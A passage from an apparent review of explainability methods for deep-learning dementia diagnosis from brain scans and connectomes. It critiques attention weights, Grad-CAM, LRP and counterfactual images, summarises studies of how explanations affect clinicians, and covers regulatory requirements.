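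*Rethinking Functional Brain Connectome Analysis* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared graph models with simpler ones on four datasets of 504 to 7,327 people. The models had to predict autism, sex and, in two of the datasets, fluid intelligence scores. Simple models such as logistic regression, which use the list of connection strengths and ignore the graph, matched the best graph models and often beat the rest.

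Han and colleagues then varied the number of connections in the graph. Several standard graph networks became less accurate with more connections and were most accurate with none, when there is no message passing. Two models stayed stable, but both had shortcuts that carry the original values past the message passing. When Han and colleagues removed these shortcuts, the accuracy of these models also fell as the number of connections increased.

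They trace the decline to the input. Most of these models represent each region by its correlations with all other regions, so each region's values already contain information about the whole brain, much of it redundant. Mixing the regions makes their values even more similar, and predictions got worse as this similarity increased.

Castellani, Wheelock and colleagues (2026), in *Bias, Measurement Error, and Double-Dipping*, found the same lack of benefit on three datasets and give a statistical explanation. A functional connectome is a noisy estimate, because each recording is short:

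$$\hat\Sigma=\Sigma+H$$

Here $\Sigma$ is a person's true connectome, $\hat\Sigma$ is the measured one, and $H$ is an error whose variance shrinks with longer recordings but not with more people. Message passing averages related regions, which removes some of the error but also blurs real differences between them. Most researchers also use the same measurement both for the regions' values and to decide which regions to connect. A correlation that is too high by chance is then more likely to become a connection, so the errors that averaging should remove also affect which regions are averaged.

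In a simplified linear setting, Castellani and colleagues proved that message passing can never improve on the raw connectome if every person has the same graph. If each person has their own graph, message passing can help, but in their model it does so only for short recordings. Deep networks are not linear, so the proof doesn't rule out gains for them.

Han and colleagues used no dementia datasets. The closest comparison for Alzheimer's disease comes from Andrews and colleagues, who used structural connectomes. Their random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 69.9% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for a graph network and 66.4% for a support vector machine. For Parkinson's disease, Xia and colleagues report 82–95% accuracy for graph models and 76% for a support vector machine. However, they had only 141 people, and they describe the settings of the competing graph models but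 not those of the support vector machine. Han and colleagues stress that simple models need careful tuning before such a comparison is fair.

All eleven models that Chen and colleagues compared with theirs are based on graphs, so we don't know whether logistic regression would also have reached 0.78. If it did, claims that their model had learned how structure and function interact in dementia would have less support, because a model without interactions could perform as well. Logistic regression would also provide a baseline for the comparison with canonical networks. If its scores, processed in the same way, highlighted the same three networks, the coupling would add nothing to the agreement.

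Message passing can also create part of the agreement between a model's patterns and known brain networks. It mixes the values of connected regions, and the strongest functional connections tend to run within canonical networks, so each region's values spread over its own network. One highly informative region can then make the whole network look important.

### Attention weights as explanations

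Chen and colleagues average attention weights over people to measure coupling, and Xia and colleagues use them to choose the most discriminative interactions. Both treat a high weight as a sign of importance. But attention weights only control how items are mixed, and an item's effect also depends on its content and on what the rest of the network does with it.

Suppose a network combines two regions. The first has an attention weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1. Later layers turn the content of the first region into 0.1 points of the dementia score and that of the second into 5 points. The contributions are then

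$$0.9\times0.1=0.09\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\times5=0.5$$

The region with a ninth of the attention contributes more than five times as much to the score.

The model of Xia and colleagues has a similar gap. It calculates a strength for each interaction between a structural and a functional region, multiplies it by an attention weight between 0 and 1, and passes the product to later layers. A strength can be exactly 0, in which case even an attention weight of 0.99 has no effect. Ranking interactions by the product would be better than ranking them by attention weight, though it would still ignore the later layers.

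In the model of Chen and colleagues, the attention weights depend on how similar the internal representations of structure and function are. A separate part of the training makes each person's two representations more similar, whatever the diagnosis, so the weights partly reflect this alignment. A difference in average attention between patients and controls does not show that the classifier uses that difference.

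Han and colleagues built a model with two pathways, one linear and one graph network with attention, and trained both together to predict fluid intelligence in children. The attention weights emphasised connections within networks, especially the default mode, somatomotor and central executive networks. The linear weights were spread much more evenly within and between networks. The top regions by attention were mostly in the central executive and default mode networks. The regions with the largest positive linear weights were in the ventral salience and somatomotor networks, and those with the largest negative linear weights were in the default mode network.

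Han and colleagues consider both patterns consistent with neuroscience and describe them as complementary. They may be right, since the pathways receive different inputs and could use different information. But the same model, predicting the same outcome, produced two different patterns, and because the literature supported both, agreement with it couldn't have shown which was faithful to the model.

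Researchers can test attention weights by changing the connectome. They replace the strengths of the connections with the highest attention with each connection's average over all participants, which keeps the input realistic. They then compare the drop in accuracy with the drop after replacing equally many randomly chosen connections of similar strength. If the two drops are about the same, the attention weights don't show what the model uses. Connections within a network carry overlapping information, so repeating the test with whole networks is also useful. A team that claims its model relies on the default mode network could replace all of that network's internal connections, do the same for random sets of regions with the same number of connections, and report both results next to the attention map.

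## Reading a map of one patient's scan

Neurologists treat one patient at a time, but most of the evidence for saliency maps comes from averages over many people. A group map can pass every check even when many of the individual maps averaged into it are wrong.

An average map can hide differences between patients. Suppose the hippocampus scores 5 in 60% of patients' maps and 0 in the rest, and every other region always scores 1. In the average map, the hippocampus scores 3, three times as much as any other region. Averaging also reduces random error. Suppose a region's true score is 1 in every patient, and the explanation method adds independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging over 100 patients reduces that standard deviation to 0.2, but in a single patient's map the score will have the wrong sign about 31% of the time.

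Even a faithful map of one scan shows how the model responded to the scan, not the state of the tissue. A badly shrunken hippocampus can get a low score if other regions already provide enough evidence for the classification. The scores don't measure disease stage either, because a network can be trained to separate patients from healthy people without learning to rank the patients by severity.

A bright map also doesn't mean that the prediction is reliable. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for radiologists, points out that even the model's probability doesn't show reliability, since a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Estimating reliability takes a separate method, such as training several networks and comparing their predictions for the same patient. If five networks give probabilities between 0.91 and 0.95, the result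 is at least stable, but a range from 0.40 to 0.95 means it is unstable, even if an individual network's map looks sharp.

### Grad-CAM values read as atrophy

In *Multi-model deep learning for dementia detection*, Bayahya, Jammal and colleagues (2025) interpret heatmap values as if they were measurements of the brain. They trained 13 models to classify ADNI scans as dementia, mild cognitive impairment or healthy, and presented Grad-CAM maps for each class.

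| Class | Reported "attention weights" | Interpretation in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia | Up to 0.95 in areas critical for memory | "Severe atrophy patterns" |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 0.72 in the hippocampus, 0.68 in the temporal lobe | "Early pathological changes" |
| Healthy | At most 0.58, in the parietal cortex | "Preserved brain architecture" |

They also state that the model focuses 91.2% of its "discriminative power" on detecting tissue loss and enlarged ventricles. The paper doesn't explain how they calculated this percentage or the weights. It also doesn't name the model that produced the maps, which matters because the models' accuracy ranged from 34% to 86%. One of them, a vision transformer, labelled every test image as dementia, and Grad-CAM would have returned a map for that model too.

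Bayahya and colleagues write that the most accurate model, which combined images with clinical information, used a "description value for each label". If this means that the clinical input described the diagnosis, the input included the answer and the model may hardly have needed the scan.

Grad-CAM values would not form a scale of atrophy even if the model were sound. They depend on gradients, and gradients can shrink as the evidence for a disease grows. Some implementations use the gradient of the predicted probability $p$. In a network with two classes, this gradient contains the factor

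$$p(1-p)$$

which is 0.24 when $p=0.60$ and about 0.01 when $p=0.99$. Suppose a pattern that responds to hippocampal shrinkage has an activation of 3 in a patient with severe atrophy ($p=0.99$) and 1 in a patient with mild atrophy ($p=0.60$). If nothing else differs, the Grad-CAM values are proportional to 0.03 and 0.24, so the patient with mild atrophy gets a value eight times as high. Plotting software often rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, and then both patients have a maximum of 1.

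The three maps may not share a scale. Researchers usually explain the score of the class that the model chose, so a healthy person's map shows support for "healthy". On that map, 0.58 in the parietal cortex would mean that the region contributed to a healthy classification, not that it had a little atrophy or that the hippocampus had less.

The choice of images also made the hippocampus likely to stand out. For each input, Bayahya and colleagues chose ten slices, 2 mm apart, to capture the hippocampus and the tissue around it, so the slices cover only about 2 cm of the brain.

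The maps show that Grad-CAM gave its highest values to the hippocampus and temporal lobe in the dementia examples. If replacing those areas in the scan with tissue from a healthy person's scan changed the model's output, that would show the output depended on them, but establishing that a patient has atrophy requires measuring the patient's brain.

### The case for individual maps

A direct measurement can appear beside the map. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* does this with W-scores, which compare a person with healthy people of the same age, sex and brain size, scanned at the same magnetic field strength:

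$$W=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{expected}}{\text{standard deviation of the residuals in healthy people}}$$

A linear regression fitted to healthy people gives the expected value. For a hippocampus that measures 2.9 ml, with an expected volume of 3.5 ml and a residual standard deviation of 0.3 ml, $W=(2.9-3.5)/0.3=-2$. If the residuals are normally distributed, only about 2% of comparable healthy people would have a smaller hippocampus.

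The framework calculates W-scores for volume, cortical thickness and LRP relevance in each region. Comparing them can reveal a problem with a patient's map. For example, if relevance in the hippocampus is unusually high but its volume is normal, the network may be responding to something other than volume, or LRP may have put the relevance in the wrong place.

Individual maps would be more valuable if they contained information beyond the diagnosis. Leonardsen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*. They trained convolutional networks to distinguish people with dementia from healthy people, computed LRP maps for individuals, and checked the maps against known patterns of atrophy. Among people with mild cognitive impairment whom researchers had followed over time, combining the maps with the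 network's own prediction improved forecasts of who would develop dementia.

This is the strongest argument for individual maps, because a forecast can turn out to be wrong, whereas a resemblance to known anatomy is easy to find. A map can add information because the network reduces a whole scan to one number, and two people with the same number can have different patterns of tissue loss.

Such a forecast can still be valid if LRP highlights the wrong places, but it doesn't show that the network used those places. Suppose a network uses only the hippocampus, but LRP also highlights the ventricles in proportion to their size because they have sharp edges. If people with large ventricles decline faster, the map will improve the forecast even though the ventricles had no influence on the network's score.

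Two comparisons would help to determine where the extra information comes from. As with brain-age maps, researchers can test whether the map improves a forecast that already includes age, cognitive test results and regional brain volumes. They can also check whether LRP maps from a network with random weights improve the forecast just as much. Even if the map failed one of these tests, a clinic could use the forecast, as long as nobody presented the map as an explanation of how the network produced it.

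Autopsy results offer some further support. *Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer's disease dementia assessment* compared a network's regional risk scores with the severity of pathology in the same regions after death. The agreement was moderate to high, and strongest in regions such as the temporal lobe, amygdala and hippocampus. The study also produced maps with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, but compared them with the pathology only qualitatively.

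Differences in overall severity could produce some of this agreement, as they could with the correlations between relevance and hippocampal volume. To show that a map locates an individual's pathology, researchers would have to subtract each person's average across regions from both measures and test whether the remaining patterns agree.

### Images that would change the model's answer

Counterfactual images, an alternative to heatmaps, show how a patient's scan would have to change for the model to give a different answer. A clinician can look at a picture with wider ventricles or a thinner cortex instead of interpreting a coloured patch.

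Peters, Lebrat and colleagues (2023), in *DBCE*, create such images by deforming the scan. They trained a network on ADNI to give an output between −1 and 1, with the boundary between healthy and Alzheimer's disease at 0. Their method lays a grid of points over a scan and moves the points, which stretches or compresses the tissue between them. It searches for the movements $\Phi$ that minimise

$$\operatorname{sign}(f(x))\,f(T_\Phi(x))+\lambda_1R_1+\lambda_2R_2+\lambda_3R_3$$

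Here $f(x)$ is the output for the original scan and $T_\Phi(x)$ is the deformed scan. The first term pushes the output towards the other class. $R_1$ penalises folds and tears, $R_2$ penalises the total amount of movement, and $R_3$ penalises movement outside the brain. The search stops when the output changes sign. This took about 33 steps and eight seconds per scan.

The deformations changed the size of the ventricles and the thickness of the temporal cortex and hippocampal area. Averaged over 235 people, the changes were concentrated in the temporal lobes and around the ventricles. Peters and colleagues trained the network from four different starting points and compared the resulting maps. Their structural similarity was 0.745, where 1 means identical, which was higher than for any gradient or Grad-CAM method they tried. Part of this similarity may come from the method itself, because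 it always produces smooth changes and mostly keeps them within the brain.

Deformed images have a clear advantage over heatmaps because the model has processed the altered scan and given a different answer, so the change is known to be sufficient to alter its answer. Other changes may also be sufficient, and the method's settings influence which one appears. Suppose a model's score is $2h+v$, where $h$ is shrinkage of the hippocampus and $v$ is enlargement of the ventricles, and a healthy person's score has to rise by 4 to change the model's answer. If the method minimises the sum of the two changes, it will alter only the hippocampus ($h=2$). If it minimises the sum of their squares, it will alter both ($h=1.6$, $v=0.8$). A clinician would see enlarged ventricles only in the second image, even though the model is the same.

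In another experiment, Peters and colleagues allowed the deformation to change only one anatomical region at a time. This rarely changed the network's answer from healthy to Alzheimer's disease. They conclude that the network combines evidence from separate parts of the brain. Telling a patient that such a network gave its answer "because of the hippocampus" would be misleading.

The method can't reveal every shortcut, because it changes only shape. If a network relies partly on the brightness that a particular scanner gives to grey matter, the method will still search for a change in shape that alters the network's classification. The result could be a convincing picture of atrophy with no sign of the shortcut.

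### Realistic images from generative models

Newer methods use generative models, which learn from many scans to produce new ones. They can change texture and brightness as well as shape, but their images often show how a brain might look under other conditions rather than explain a classifier's diagnosis. For example, *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model* (2025) alters information about a person, such as their age, and generates a matching scan. Researchers would have to run a diagnostic classifier on that scan to learn anything about the classifier.

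A generator can also change more than its users intended. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared six generators trained on ADNI scans. Each generator had to change the volume of a single region, such as the frontal lobe, and segmentation software then measured seven regions in the result. The generators usually changed the target as requested, but four of the seven regions had consistently larger errors when they were supposed to stay the same than when they were the target. In one example, a generator meant to change only the parietal lobe shrank it and also enlarged the frontal lobe.

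Of the generators, a simple autoencoder, which compresses a scan and reconstructs it, came closest to the requested volumes but produced blurry images. A more elaborate version produced the most realistic images, which were hard to distinguish statistically from real scans, but its errors in the target volumes were 1.8 to 3.3 times as large. People who judge the images by eye would probably choose this less accurate version.

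*Latent Causal Modeling for 3D Brain MRI Counterfactuals* (2024) compared 400 generated scans with 400 real ones. The average volumes differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations, a very small difference, in half of the 24 regions and by more in the rest. Close averages don't show that any particular generated scan is right for the person it is supposed to depict.

A realistic altered scan can make it hard to tell which features a classifier uses. In real patients, large ventricles and small hippocampi tend to occur together, so a generator that has learned to make a brain look like it has Alzheimer's disease will probably change both. If the classifier responds only to the ventricles, its output will still change, and a viewer may wrongly conclude that it also uses the hippocampus. To check, researchers can apply the two changes separately and record the classifier's output each time.

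Connectomes need numerical checks even more than scans do, because few people could spot an unrealistic one by eye. *Brain-Atlas-Guided Generative Counterfactual Attention for Explainable Cognitive Decline Diagnosis Using Multimodal Connectomes* (2026) notes that a realistic connectome has to be symmetric and keep the structure of brain networks.

### How explanations affect clinicians

Dementia research has produced mostly small studies of doctors' opinions, such as the survey of five doctors described earlier. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* describes consultations with four radiologists and two neurologists. The review *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* found very few papers that included feedback from medical experts. Evidence about whether heatmaps make diagnoses more accurate therefore comes from studies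 of other diseases.

In the most relevant experiment, *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 35 neurosurgeons and trainees to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The participants graded each scan unaided, then could revise their answer after seeing a model's prediction and again after seeing a SmoothGrad map.

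| Information available | Average accuracy | Answers changed to correct | Answers changed to incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 82.5% | – | – |
| Scan and prediction | 87.7% | 36 | 8 |
| Scan, prediction and heatmap | 88.5% | 9 | 4 |

The prediction significantly improved accuracy, but the heatmap added no significant gain. The model alone reached 88%, and the participants did not do significantly better even with the heatmap. The small final increase could also have come from looking at the scan a third time, because the heatmap always came last. But the model was wrong on only three of the 25 scans, so the experiment had little chance of showing whether heatmaps help doctors catch the model's mistakes.

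Participants also rated how well each map matched their own judgement. Among the four examples Jin and colleagues chose as illustrations, a map for a wrong prediction received an average of 6.7 out of 10, while one for a correct prediction received 3.1. A doctor who decides whether to trust a prediction by how plausible its map looks can therefore accept a wrong prediction or reject a correct one, though these selected examples don't show how common the problem is.

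Trust in the model rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 after participants saw figures for its accuracy. It was 6.6 after they had used the predictions and heatmaps.

Results from other kinds of medical imaging are similar. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a study of skin images, AI predictions raised clinicians' balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and adding explanations did not improve it further. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies of AI explanations across medicine. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and worsened in two.

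A more favourable review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, covered 51 studies and found better decisions in 23 of the 34 that measured them. But some of the gains it attributes to explanations seem to have come from the predictions. The review counts the brain tumour experiment as a success because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, although almost all of that increase came before anyone saw a heatmap.

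Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, both with designs meant to make clinicians compare alternatives. In another, clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time even on cases where its prediction was deliberately wrong. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a trial in which 45 physicians in an emergency department received predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays during routine work but did not change their diagnoses.

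Counterfactual images beat LRP and another heatmap method on understanding, trust and satisfaction in the largest of these experiments, which had 118 participants. But the participants weren't medical experts, and greater trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators ask for information that lets clinicians use a system safely, but they don't require heatmaps. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that analyses medical images as a medical device, even if the software includes explanations. In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles on transparency, in which they call for information about a product's intended use, performance, limitations and data, and, where appropriate, how the model works.

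The European Union's AI Act classifies many medical AI systems as high-risk. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these obligations to 2 August 2028 for AI built into medical devices.

According to the 2026 review, the AI Act's individual right to an explanation does not apply to medical devices, and EU data protection law creates no universal right to a technical explanation of every AI-assisted medical decision. A hospital therefore can't assume that the law requires a heatmap with each result, or that attaching one will satisfy a legal duty. Papers on explainable AI sometimes overstate the law. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, for example, refers to a "right to explanation" under EU law that requires AI systems to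 explain their decisions.

There is also no accepted standard for judging an explanation's quality. The review cites a survey of 490 radiology studies that used deep learning. Of these, 179 included explanations, and only one formally measured their quality.

### Wording for a patient's report

The table gives sample statements for a hypothetical patient. Each statement needs its own check, and passing one check does not justify the other statements.

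| What a report may say | Check needed | What it may not say on this basis |
|---|---|---|
| "The model gave this scan an Alzheimer's score of 0.82." | The scan comes from a type of scanner and patient on which the team has tested the model. | "The patient has an 82% chance of Alzheimer's disease." (This needs evidence that about 82% of similar patients with this score have the disease.) |
| "The left hippocampus is 2.0 standard deviations smaller than expected for age, sex and head size." | Someone has inspected the outline of the hippocampus, and the healthy comparison group is suitable. | "The bright hippocampus on the heatmap shows severe atrophy." |
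| "The heatmap gives its highest scores to the left hippocampus." | The method finds the correct region in individual scans when the answer is known, and retrained networks give similar maps for this patient. | "The model recognised Alzheimer's disease in the left hippocampus." |
| "Replacing the left hippocampus with one from a comparable healthy person lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.55." | Swapping hippocampi between patients hardly changes the score. | "Damage to the left hippocampus is causing the patient's symptoms." |
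| "The changes shown in this image would alter the model's answer." | The team has run the model on the image and measured every region that changed. | "This is how the patient's brain will look if the disease progresses." |
| "In a follow-up study, people with similar maps developed dementia more often." | The finding holds in a separate group, after accounting for age, cognitive tests and brain volumes. | "The map shows that this patient will develop dementia." |

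If the explanation method has not passed its checks, the report should leave out the heatmap. A warning beneath the image probably won't be enough, because people readily accept a plausible map. The report can still include the measured brain volumes, because they don't depend on the network.
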